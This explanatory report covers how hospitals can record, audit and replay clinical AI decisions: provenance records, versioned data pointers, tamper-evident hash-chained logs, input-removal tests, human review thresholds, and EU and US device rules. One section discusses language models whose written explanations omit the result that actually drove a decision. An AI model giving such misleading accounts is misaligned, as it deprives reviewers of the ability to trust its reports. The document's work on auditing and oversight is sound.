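A hospital could shorten each record without losing much by storing the model card, the policy and the measures against bias once and referring to them, because they stay the same for months. The sources, the prompt, the times and the verifier change with every decision, but together they take up a page or less when the prompt is short.

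### What an access log leaves out

The US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), requires care providers, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems with electronic patient data. Hospitals usually comply by keeping access logs, so building a separate record of what an AI system read and did may seem wasteful.

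In the HL7 specification, Provenance describes how data came into being, while AuditEvent describes how people and systems used it. *provenance vs audit it is not* (2016) explains the difference with a clinician who reads many parts of a chart and then orders a procedure. One Provenance record for the order would point to the evidence she considered important. The access log would list everything she opened, and creating the order usually adds two or more entries because several systems record the same action.

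For the care plan, the log might show that the AI system opened 200 laboratory results and 30 notes between 14:04 and 14:05. That list would include the potassium result, but not its value, the prompt or the model release. Some logs record only a search, such as "all laboratory results for this patient". An auditor could run the search again, but would get the results on file today. If the AI system uses one account for all its work, its reads for the care plan look the same as its reads for a billing summary a minute earlier.

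A clinician can cite only the important evidence because she can explain her choice under questioning. This works less well for an AI system, because if the system selects which sources to record as relevant, the record contains its own account of its reasoning, which may be wrong. In HL7's later draft, the record instead lists the resources "provided to the AI", which the calling program can log without querying the model. That list is longer, and nobody can tell from it which source shaped the plan without re-running the decision.

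Hospitals still need the log because an AI system could open the wrong patient's chart and write nothing, leaving no output for a Provenance record to describe. Only the log would show the intrusion. The log can also expose a faulty Provenance record. According to HL7, the application that makes a change prepares the Provenance, whereas audit entries arise as events occur. If the planning software lists the potassium result as a source, but the chart's own log does not show anyone opening that result, one of the two records is wrong.

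### How a pointer survives a correction

Two days after the woman goes home, the laboratory discovers that the 4.6 came from another patient's tube. Her own sample measured 5.4, and the laboratory corrects the result. If it had reported 5.4 originally, the hospital's protocol would have called for a repeat test within two days instead of seven.

In FHIR, the correction creates version 2 of the same resource, and anyone who opens Observation/881 now gets 5.4. If the Provenance record pointed to that address, an investigator would conclude that the AI system had ignored a high value and that the doctor had missed it too. A pointer to a numbered version, Observation/881/_history/1, still returns the original 4.6. The investigator can then see that the plan was reasonable given the information available and that the fault lay with the laboratory.

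Oracle's *vRead* documents this form of address. The HL7 specification defines the request but lets each server choose whether to support it. Google Cloud's *Method* describes a product that returns old versions by number. In a 2020 developer discussion, *use of _history / versions*, one participant wrote that their system did not support version-specific retrieval. Before relying on such pointers, a hospital should therefore test whether its own EHR returns an old version, and it should test again after changing EHR vendors.

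The alternative is to store a copy of each value in the decision record. After the correction, the options compare like this:

| Stored in the decision record | Value the investigator finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer without a version | 5.4 | Leads to data that the system never read |
| Pointer to version 1 | 4.6 | Fails if the chart discards or withholds old versions |
| Copy of the value | 4.6 | Creates another set of patient data to protect |
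| Pointer to version 1 and a hash | 4.6, with a check for alterations | If the old version is gone, the hash cannot restore it |

HL7's specification describes pointers to a Provenance record's target as "usually version specific", but in the care-plan example neither the targets nor the sources have version numbers. The sample decision record from Wu and colleagues has a similar gap. Its pointers include a search for the patient's most recent creatinine result and a search for all active prescriptions, and either could return something different a week later. The record also holds a hash of the data, which would show that the data had changed but could not be used to recover the original creatinine result.

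Many inputs have no version in the chart. Doctronic's system relies on a patient's typed answers and on the response from the Surescripts network. A hospital could not look up either of these later at a numbered address, and they may be lost if the company doesn't copy them when they arrive. The same is true of a prompt that a doctor types.

Guidelines also change, so *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes recording the exact section and version of each guideline that a system uses. It also proposes logging every update to the system's medical library, so that an auditor can see what the library contained on the day of a decision. The design is a concept with no prototype, but a hospital could adopt this part of it without much difficulty, since a copy of a guideline contains no patient data.

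### Limits on copying patient data

Copying everything into the log would help investigators most, but it would also pose the greatest risk to patient privacy. HIPAA requires organizations to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use or disclose to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This limit does not apply when a provider requests information for treatment, so a doctor has wide freedom to obtain a patient's records. Reviewing old AI decisions for quality is not treatment, so a hospital needs a reason for each kind of data it keeps in the log.

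The potassium result and the protocol are easy to justify for the care plan. The full summary of the woman's stay is harder to justify, because it may mention her husband's drinking or an old psychiatric admission unrelated to the plan. If the calling program pastes the whole summary into the prompt, a log of prompts will contain these details, even though the hospital decided not to copy the summary itself. HL7 warns that prompts may contain sensitive data and so need protection.

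Copies can also cause clinical errors. The decision record should keep the wrong value of 4.6, because that is what the system read. But another AI system could find the 4.6 and treat it as a current result, even after the chart has been corrected. Decision records therefore belong outside the chart, in a store that care-planning software cannot search.

A reasonable compromise is to use versioned pointers for data that the chart keeps and to copy only inputs that exist nowhere else. A hash stored with each pointer can confirm that the old version is unchanged. The hospital can limit access to the copies to staff who investigate incidents, and delete the copies after a fixed period. Versioned pointers work only if the EHR keeps old versions, so a hospital whose EHR discards them must either copy more data or accept that some decisions will be impossible to reconstruct.

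A hash isn't automatically anonymous. A potassium result between 2.0 and 8.0, recorded to one decimal place, has only 61 possible values, so anyone who obtained a hash of the result alone could hash all 61 and see which one matched. Hashing the result together with a long, secret random number prevents this.

### Freezing the data before the AI proposes anything

Provenance usually documents a change that has already happened, but ClinGuard, the Duke University proposal from October 2026, starts its record before the AI system proposes anything. It is designed for coordination tasks, such as arranging a place in a nursing facility, and separates the language model that suggests an action from the fixed program that checks it.

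Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a patient due to move to a nursing facility. A discharge order arrives at 14:02:11. At 14:02:45, ClinGuard freezes the relevant data and computes a hash of them. The language model then proposes sending a referral packet. The checking program compares the proposal with the frozen data and the hospital's written rules, and finds that a required screening form is missing. The result is in the log by 14:03:10.

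Each check ends in one of four verdicts. APPROVE allows the action, and REVISE sends the proposal back with a list of what is missing, as happened here. VETO blocks a prohibited action, and ESCALATE refers the case to a person. If the program can't settle a question from the data, it isn't allowed to approve the action.

The log entry for the nursing-facility case contains the failed rule and its version number, 2.1. The version matters because the same facts could pass under version 2.2, and an auditor who checked the decision against today's rules might wrongly call it a mistake. The entry also lists two facilities that the system rejected. One was closest to the family, but nobody had verified that it could provide the necessary care. The other could provide it but was outside the patient's insurance network. If the family later asks why their mother didn't go to the closest facility,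 the entry has the reason recorded at the time of the decision.

ClinGuard also takes no action if it cannot write to its log. This guarantees a record of every approved action, but routine work stops whenever the log is down, so hospitals would need staff ready to take over.

ClinGuard has not run in live care. In the main load test, on old hospital records, it processed 674 transactions and approved none, partly because the records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contacts. The tests therefore produced no record of an action that ClinGuard approved and carried out, which is the kind of record an investigator would need after a patient was harmed. The link for writing to a commercial EHR has been specified but not built. Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke in which ClinGuard first runs silently and then acts only with human sign-off. Three of the five researchers are inventors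 on a pending patent application for the system.

### What a hash can prove

ClinGuard protects its log with a chain of hashes, in which the code for each entry depends on the code before it. A toy version multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the woman's care plan, the entries are the potassium value without its decimal point (46), the time of the draft (1405) and the time of the approval (1420).

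Now suppose that someone at the hospital wants the doctor to take the blame and changes the potassium in the log from 4.6 to 5.4:

| Entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium read | 46 | 54 |
| Draft at 14:05 | 730 | 786 |
| Approval at 14:20 | 548 | 940 |

If someone changes only the potassium value, the first stored code no longer matches its entry, and anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. Replacing that code as well moves the mismatch to the second entry. In the toy version, someone could also easily find a different entry with the same code. ClinGuard uses SHA-256, a far stronger method, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for it. ClinGuard took about two-thirds of a second to check a chain of 100,000 entries, so a hospital could easily run the check every night.

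But the culprit could also recalculate all three codes. The new chain of 54, 786 and 940 would be consistent, so nobody could detect the fraud from the log alone. Deleting the last entry would also go undetected, because the remaining codes, 46 and 730, would still be consistent. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their log as tamper-evident and explicitly do not claim that it is impossible to alter.

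ClinGuard also signs each entry with a secret key, which a forger would have to obtain. The hospital keeps the log on storage that does not allow overwriting, gives its oversight staff a read-only copy, and regularly sends the latest code to an outside party. If that party holds the number 548, neither the forged chain nor the shortened one will match. Entries written since the last code was sent lack this protection, so a hospital that sends a code once a week leaves up to a week of entries more exposed.

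Some designs use a blockchain, a log that several organizations hold jointly. Alu and Oluwadare describe one whose entries "can never be deleted", which is a serious drawback if an entry contains patient data. Wu and colleagues see no benefit from shared control within a single hospital, but consider it relevant when the parties have no common administrator, for example when a hospital and an insurer disagree about which therapy notes the insurer had when it denied payment.

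Even a hash held by an outsider proves only that the record has not changed since the deposit. The hash would still match if the record contained the 4.6 from the wrong patient's tube, or if the planning software had omitted the potassium result from its list of sources. An auditor could detect the wrong tube from the laboratory's correction and the missing source from the access log.

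## Replaying a recorded decision to find what it rested on

An unaltered decision record shows what an AI system read, but the system may not have depended on every result it read. Clinicians examine a similar question about doctors at morbidity and mortality conferences, regular meetings about cases that went badly, by asking what the team knew at each step and why someone did or didn't order a test. With an AI system, reviewers can also rerun the decision with one result missing and see whether the answer changes.

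*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, a study from November 2026, opens with a patient who has pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. Doctors may first look for a complication of the operation, but the cause may be a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They can miss it if they stop at the first plausible diagnosis. To review such a case, clinicians need to know which diagnoses the agent was considering and which result changed its assessment.

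### Why an agent's explanation can omit the deciding result

Most clinical AI agents use language models that write out their reasoning and their requests for data. The requests are good evidence of what the agent did, because other software carried them out. The reasoning is weaker evidence, because the model generates it like any other text and nothing in that process checks it against whatever produced the decision. The study cites a 2023 paper on this problem by Turpin and colleagues, *Language models don't always say what they think*.

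Suppose an agent diagnoses an inflamed gallbladder and gives the patient's fever, tender abdomen and high white-cell count as its reasons. All three findings are in the chart and fit the diagnosis, so a reviewer would probably accept the explanation. But the agent may have relied on a sentence in an ultrasound report that it didn't mention. If, on replay, it gives the same diagnosis when the three findings are removed but a different one when the report is removed, the explanation was misleading.

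Written explanations are still useful. A reviewer can check them for false statements, and they suggest which inputs to test first.

### A work-up made of fixed questions

The study's agent, Decision2Care, uses a decision model that answers questions by giving a probability to each option in a fixed list. The agent writes no explanations. A separate program, the controller, turns the probabilities into actions under fixed rules, a division of labour similar to ClinGuard's. When the question is which action to take, the controller carries out the most probable one. When the question is whether to order a particular laboratory test, the controller orders it if the probability is at least 0.5.

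A work-up proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives the patient's recorded history and sex.
2. The controller asks what to do next. The options are a physical examination, vital signs, laboratory tests, imaging, a review of home medicines, or a final diagnosis.
3. Further questions settle the details, such as which part of the body to scan.
4. The controller retrieves the recorded findings, adds them to the patient's data and returns to step 2.
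5. Once the model chooses to make a final diagnosis, the controller leads it through the standard catalogue of diagnosis codes, from broad chapters down to a single code.

The model answers an average of 233 questions per patient. Decision2Care logs each question with the patient data used to answer it, the probabilities and the rule applied. A reviewer can therefore see the options the agent rejected and ask any question again with the same data.

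The log gives the conference only part of the reason nobody ordered a test. For example, it may show that the controller skipped a heart-enzyme test because the model gave it a probability of 0.41, below the 0.5 threshold. It doesn't show why the model gave 0.41 instead of 0.6. To find out, the reviewer has to change the patient data given to the model and run the model again.

The same kind of log covers treatment. For one patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the agent first chose a combination containing ceftriaxone, a related drug. An allergy check flagged it, then flagged a second combination containing cefazolin, another related drug. The third combination passed. A reviewer can see both rejected combinations and why each was rejected.

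A fixed list of options keeps the agent from ordering a test that doesn't exist, but also from choosing a suitable test or treatment that the designers left off.

### Results from 546 emergency admissions

The researchers tested Decision2Care on records of 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. They excluded admissions whose history gave away the diagnosis. For comparison, they ran MIRA-v2, an agent that writes out its reasoning, with three different language models:

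| System | Correct diagnoses | Median time per patient | Cost of one run on all 546 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $20.50 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $69.10 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $79.70 |

Decision2Care is faster and easier to review than the most accurate text-writing agent, but it correctly diagnosed about five fewer patients in every hundred. More than half of that gap came from gallbladder inflammation, which Decision2Care often coded as gallstones without inflammation. The gap may not be inherent in the design, since another decision model in the same controller did much better on this disease and scored 87.2% overall.

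Accuracy also varied by disease. Decision2Care diagnosed 99.9% of appendicitis cases correctly but only 45.7% of pneumonia cases. However, just 21 patients had pneumonia, and MIRA-v2 also did poorly on them. Appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation accounted for half of admissions, so a hospital with a different mix of patients could get a different overall result.

The two agents also had different inputs. Decision2Care received the recorded history directly, which in 164 admissions included information on the patient's time in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient that was told to limit what it disclosed about that time. As with the sepsis alerts, an account of what staff have already done can reveal what they suspect.

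For the patient with abdominal pain after gallbladder surgery, the researchers followed the probabilities through the work-up:

| Information available | Probability of pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|
| History only | 0.05 |
| After the abdominal scan | 0.45 |
| After the chest scan | 0.96 |

At the start, the model gave gallbladder inflammation a probability of 0.89, although the patient's gallbladder had already been removed. The history mentioned the inflammation as the reason for that operation. The chest scan then settled the diagnosis, as a clinician would expect.

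The researchers picked this case from those with the largest changes. In 71.4% of work-ups, the correct disease was already the most probable before any test, so tests usually made less difference than in this case. That share rose to 93.3% by the end.

These probabilities also had no effect on the work-up, because the researchers calculated them afterwards from the saved data. The 0.45 shows how the model assessed the patient before the chest scan, but the agent ordered the scan in response to a separate question about what to do next.

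All of these data are retrospective, which limits what the agent could learn from a test it requested. The data included a report for 72% of the CT scans it requested, 63% of the ultrasounds and 15% of the MRIs. For the rest, the agent received a message that the study was unavailable. In live care, the hospital could have done the scan, and the result might have improved the diagnosis or misled the agent.

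### Removing a result and asking again

To find out which results the diagnoses depended on, the researchers deleted one type of information at a time from the completed charts and repeated the diagnosis:

| Information removed | Patients who had it | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase | 152 | −9.9 points |
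| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis patients only | 37 | −54.1 points |
| Routine blood tests, examination or vital signs | Varies | 1.3 points or less |

Lipase and amylase are enzymes that an inflamed pancreas releases into the blood. Without the test results for these enzymes, the agent got 20 fewer of the 37 pancreatitis diagnoses right. Its diagnoses therefore depended on these results, which is reassuring because diagnostic guidelines for pancreatitis use the same enzymes.

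The removal test alone could not have shown that this dependence was appropriate, because it would have given the same result if the agent had relied on a misleading phrase in a scan report. Someone has to compare the result with a guideline or a clinician's judgement. In a separate experiment on predicting deaths, three intensive-care clinicians marked the records they considered essential for 72 patients. The agent had read 92.8% of those records, so it was at least consulting most of the records that clinicians wanted.

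The agent may have used an input even if removing it changes nothing. A fever could appear in both the vital signs and the history, so the agent would need only one of them. The physical examination could also matter early in the work-up by leading the agent to the right scan, but the researchers deleted it only from completed charts, which already contained the scan report.

Removing inputs in pairs can reveal such overlaps. A chart with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, which Decision2Care could test in about seven minutes at 2.2 seconds per work-up. MIRA-v2 would need almost five hours.

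A reviewer can also replace a value instead of removing it. Take the first decision about the woman on lisinopril, when the system read an old potassium of 4.4 and missed the new result of 5.8. If the system recorded probabilities, a reviewer might get these invented results:

| Potassium in the rerun | Probability of continuing lisinopril |
|---|---|
| 4.4, as originally read | 0.92 |
| Removed | 0.90 |
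| 5.8, the new result | 0.15 |

The third row shows that the system would have responded to a high potassium value, although the second row alone would suggest that potassium played no part. The hospital should therefore make sure that the system gets new results in time. If the third row had also been 0.90, newer results would not have helped, and the hospital would need to fix or replace the system.

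Small differences mean little, because the model's answers vary slightly even when the input stays the same. When the researchers repeated treatment questions with identical data, 73 of 3,875 decisions to treat fell below the 0.5 threshold. A reviewer therefore needs to repeat the original decision several times before attributing a change to the missing result.

The rerun also has to use the exact input the model received. In the experiment on predicting deaths, a formatting error stripped the numbers from 11 laboratory results before they reached the agent. An access log could list those results as opened, and a pointer to the chart would return the correct numbers. Only a copy of the text sent to the model would show that the numbers were missing.

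### Four confident errors

At the end of each work-up, Decision2Care asks the model for the probability that its diagnosis is correct. The researchers simulated a policy of sending every patient with a probability below 0.70 to a clinician:

| Group | Patients | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 269 | 4 |
| Sent to a clinician | 277 | 67 |

A clinician would therefore find an error in about one in four cases reviewed. The probability was useful for sorting these patients, but a hospital would have to check the threshold on its own patients before relying on it.

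The four accepted errors involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each case, the agent's confidence jumped after a single imaging report, from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. When the researchers deleted that report, the agent got three of the four right.

In the fourth case, the patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder. The agent adopted that as its diagnosis and never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. Adding the chart's result for lipase, one of those enzymes, didn't change the diagnosis but lowered the agent's confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician. A test that only removes inputs could not have found this problem, because the agent had never requested the missing result.

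Another of the four errors is debatable. A CT scan on the day after gallbladder surgery showed bleeding in the abdomen, and the agent gave bleeding as the diagnosis. The hospital's records listed the inflammation that had led to the operation. Deleting the scan report made the agent's diagnosis match the records, but no doctor would want it to ignore bleeding after surgery.

The researchers also replaced the decisive results with normal ones. The agent then sent about 96% of patients to a clinician, as it should when the evidence is poor. But about one in six of the diagnoses it still accepted was wrong, compared with one in 67 with the full record. A confidence threshold that works with complete charts may therefore be less reliable when important results are misleading.

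### Who makes the model, and whether it can be rerun later

Decision2Care's main decision model is Jev, from TypeSafe AI, which the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida founded with two others (Kumari, 2026, *What is Jev?*). The study reports no specific funding and declares no ties between its authors and TypeSafe AI. Several authors have interests in other companies, including shares in the medical technology firms Synagen and StratifAI. Two helped develop MIRA-v2, the comparison agent, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

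Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* notes that Jev can misclassify information or respond to the literal wording instead of the meaning, which fits the error with the ultrasound report. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, claims that the model "can't hallucinate" because it doesn't generate free text, but it can still be wrong in these ways.

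According to Tom's Hardware, irrelevant information also lowers Jev's accuracy. In a removal test, deleting a long report could therefore change the answer just by shortening the input. A reviewer can check for this by deleting an irrelevant passage of similar length instead.

A hospital that wants to replay a decision a year later also needs the same version of the model. The study used Jev 1.13.0. Version 1.14.0 had nearly the same overall accuracy, at 85.6%, but could still give a different answer for a particular patient. If the company withdraws the old version, the hospital can no longer test the model that made the decision. The researchers also ran two alternative models on their own hardware, and a hospital could archive a copy of such a model with its records.

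### Unsafe decisions before a correct diagnosis

The researchers scored Decision2Care's work-ups mainly by their final diagnosis. But a missed treatment on the first day can harm a patient even if the diagnosis is right by the end of the week. Chen and colleagues looked for such errors in their November 2026 step-by-step audit.

The audit covered 300 cases, including heart patients from hospitals in China and Boston and a public set of teaching cases called ASCENT. At each step, an AI system received the new test results but not the doctors' assessments or plans. It then proposed which tests to order, which treatments to give and whether to discharge the patient. If the researchers were unsure of a fact's timing, they released it on the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold information rather than reveal it early.

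Raters scored each decision for clinical validity and for the harm it could cause if someone followed it. The most dangerous element determined the harm score, so one missing drug could get an otherwise good plan rated potentially unsafe. A language model rated every decision. For a sample of 300 complete replays, three people with clinical backgrounds also rated each one, and senior physicians settled their largest disagreements. The published rates are based on these human ratings.

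Among replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, the following shares included at least one bad decision along the way:

| Source | Average steps per case | Potentially unsafe decision (95% interval) | Clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% (42.9–66.9%) | 24.8% |
| Boston hospital | 5.8 | 76.2% (59.5–87.5%) | 51.0% |
| ASCENT teaching cases | 2.7 | 39.6% (25.8–55.3%) | 24.3% |

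The differences between sources don't show that the systems suited Chinese patients better. A case with more steps gives a system more chances to make a bad decision. The strongest systems also ran only on the Chinese cases, because the Boston data's terms of use didn't allow the text to be sent to outside services.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of the replays with an acceptable diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision. Only about 59 of every 100 cases therefore had an acceptable diagnosis and no potentially unsafe decision. The most common fault across systems was leaving out an urgent action, which is easy to miss in a record that lists only what the system did.

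The rates depend heavily on who does the rating. The language model rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the human ratings. Ten clinical raters who assessed the same 50 errors also agreed little on potential harm, with an agreement score of 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To track its own rate over time, a hospital would need to keep the same raters or the same written standard.

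The audit also has no comparable rate for doctors. Because it replayed real cases, the patients had already received care from their own doctors. If an AI system omitted a heart drug on the first day, the next day's results could still come from a patient who had received it. The audit can therefore show that a proposal was risky, but not what would have happened if someone had followed it.

### Choosing which finished audits a person checks

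Clinical raters made 4,116 ratings for the trajectory audit, far more work than most hospitals could repeat regularly. AI agents could do part of this reviewing, but someone would then have to decide which of their findings need checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a September study from the AI company Scale AI, proposes a method for deciding this.

They tested it on CliniCARE-Bench, a set of questions about completed patient records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the time of the scan, compare creatinine results from before and after it, check whether the patient was already on long-term dialysis, and apply the clinical definition. It then answers "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", cites its evidence, and states its confidence.

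Answers above a confidence threshold stand without review, and a person checks the rest. The reliability of the combined process is

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is their accuracy, and *h* is the accuracy of the answers after human review.

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 72% right, and people review 300 of its answers:

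| Situation | Correct among 700 accepted | Correct among 300 reviewed | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is no better than chance; reviewers reach 90% | 504 | 270 | 77.4% |
| Confidence is useful; reviewers reach 90% | 560 | 270 | 83.0% |
| Confidence is useful; reviewers approve everything | 560 | 160 | 72.0% |

Useful confidence scores direct reviewers to more of the errors, but the process gains nothing if the reviewers approve every answer.

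Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 agents on 750 cases. They chose each agent's threshold on one group of cases and tested it on another, which prevents a threshold from looking good only because it fits the cases used to choose it. To qualify, the combined process had to be at least 76% reliable after allowing for chance. Two agents with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

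| Agent | Accuracy alone | Answers needing human review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

For 10,000 audits, choosing GPT-5.4 would mean about 960 more reviews. A hospital that compared only accuracy would miss this difference.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes a success rate for the human reviewers instead of measuring it. Reviewers receive the cases in which the agent had the least confidence, which may also be the hardest for people. Automation bias could lower their accuracy further. A hospital could use the method to calculate the lowest human success rate at which a policy still qualifies, then test its own reviewers against that figure before adopting the policy.

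A target of 76% would also leave up to about one audit in four wrong. That might be acceptable for finding charts that deserve a closer look, but not for deciding whether a treatment had injured a patient. Errors made with high confidence, like Decision2Care's four wrong diagnoses, never reach a human reviewer under a threshold, so the hospital would also have to check a random sample of the answers it accepted without review.

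## European and US device rules on inputs and logs

A reviewer can rerun an AI system's decision only if someone kept the exact inputs. Hospitals and vendors can choose to keep them, or regulators can require them to. Many clinical AI systems legally count as medical devices. Device rules in Europe and the United States cover some of the data these systems may use and some of the events they must log. The EU's AI Act requires logs but leaves their contents largely open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the type of input when deciding whether software is a device. Its older rules for automatic insulin dosing are the most specific, as they set numerical accuracy limits for the sensor and list the events to store.

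### Clinical systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Most clinical systems in this class are there because they are medical devices. To qualify this way, according to *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI (Lohachab, Jung and colleagues, 2026), the AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

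The Act's Annex III lists further uses that are high-risk even if the software isn't a device. They include sorting emergency patients by urgency, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and setting prices for health insurance. A private insurer's tool for judging individual claims, the kind that California's statute regulates, isn't clearly on that list.

The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for products such as medical devices, but an amendment in 2026 postponed both dates. *Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the article on logging, now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. A company that sells treatment software as a medical device therefore has until August 2028 to build the logs.

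### Who specifies the inputs and who keeps the logs

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. As adopted in 2024, the articles that matter most here are these:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging for the system's lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions for use, with specifications for the input data where appropriate |
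| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversight; keep the logs under its control for at least six months; ensure that input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |

Article 13 comes closest to requiring an input specification, but it doesn't list what the specification must contain. A provider could write "laboratory results from the EHR" and leave out how old a result may be or what the system does if there isn't one.

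Article 26 is more unusual because it makes the hospital partly responsible for the inputs. If the hospital gives the renewal system a copy of the chart that the hospital updates overnight, it controls that copy, and yesterday's potassium may not be relevant to a decision this morning. If the vendor runs the connection, the hospital could reply that it doesn't control the data. The word "representative" could cover a hospital that uses a model on children when the instructions describe adults, but it is hard to apply to one patient's stale blood test because it better fits a group of patients.

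Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and overrule it. They don't have to approve every output, so renewals that physicians only sample afterwards, as Utah plans for its third phase, might meet that standard.

### What Article 12 requires in a log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must cover events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its operation while a deployer is using it.

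The EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification (for example, recognizing faces in a crowd). The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This list doesn't apply to clinical systems, so the Act doesn't expressly require a log of the input to a treatment recommendation. If a similar list did apply, a reviewer of the case of the woman on lisinopril would have the session at 10:02, the copy of the chart the system searched, the potassium of 4.4, and the name of the doctor, which would be enough to show that the system never read the 5.8.

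Two vendors could therefore build very different logs. One might follow the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, and log every run of the model so that engineers can later find inputs that caused unwanted behaviour. Another might store only "recommendation generated, 10:02, no error". A regulator could argue that the second log is useless for identifying risks. The vendor could answer that the Act requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". No court has interpreted that phrase for a clinical system, since the article doesn't apply yet.

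A technical standard should eventually narrow the range. European standards bodies want to use ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, to support the Act, but it was still a draft in 2025. Slow progress on standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Without a finished standard, vendors have to design their logs from the article's wording.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on workflows that people and AI share, argues that even a detailed technical log is not enough. According to the paper, companies usually log such things as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation, or oversight that nobody actually exercised.

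The lisinopril case supports this. A technical log would contain the 4.4, but not whether the doctor assumed the system had checked for tests in progress. The paper's legal claim, that logs without such information don't conform to Article 12, is more debatable, because the article doesn't mention roles or delegation. Although a vendor can't log an assumption the doctor never expressed, it can log what the screen displayed and what the doctor opened, which would at least show whether the assumption was reasonable.

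The six-month minimum for keeping logs is long enough for a patient who reaches hospital a week after the decision, but it would be far too short for an error like the one in the kidney equation, which transplant centres had to correct with laboratory reports from years earlier. A vendor that follows only the Act could delete its logs before a patient has hired a lawyer. Other laws can require longer storage, and a hospital could keep the logs for as long as the medical record.

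### When US law treats decision support as a device

In the United States, much clinical software escapes device regulation altogether. Congress changed the definition of a device in December 2016, and the statute, as printed by govinfo, the US government's publishing service, now excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that collects signals, such as a heart monitor.
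2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, which can be about the patient or general, such as a guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected one on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds some helpful clarifications but no fundamental move towards deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA didn't ask for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes that were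 more than minor. The guidance is not binding, so a company may use another approach that satisfies the statute.

### How the type of input decides

A potassium test illustrates the first two conditions. Under the guidance (FDA, 2026), software that converts the laboratory instrument's electrical response into a potassium level is a device. Software that reads the finished result in the EHR uses medical information, so it can stay outside device regulation if it meets the other conditions.

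The same measurement can change category if someone takes it often enough. The FDA's examples include these:

| Input | Category |
|---|---|
| One glucose result from a laboratory | Medical information |
| Glucose sensor readings every 30 minutes | Pattern |
| Daily blood panels for a hospital patient | Medical information |
| Hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Pattern |
| Heart-enzyme results over 24 hours, used to estimate the size of a heart attack | Pattern |
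| A radiologist's written report | Medical information |
| The scan behind that report | Medical image |

The boundary for repeated measurements seems to lie between hourly and daily, but the FDA does not specify a frequency and acknowledges a continuum. A developer with potassium results every six hours would have to guess which side of the boundary they fall on or ask the FDA.

This boundary also gives developers a reason to use less data. Software that reads only the latest potassium result may avoid regulation, while software that tracks a rapid rise over one day may not, even though the rise could be the more useful warning. A reasonable argument for the distinction is that a doctor can check a single result, whereas nobody can check a genetic sequence or a week of sensor readings by eye. But a single result can be wrong or out of date, and the doctor may see no sign of it.

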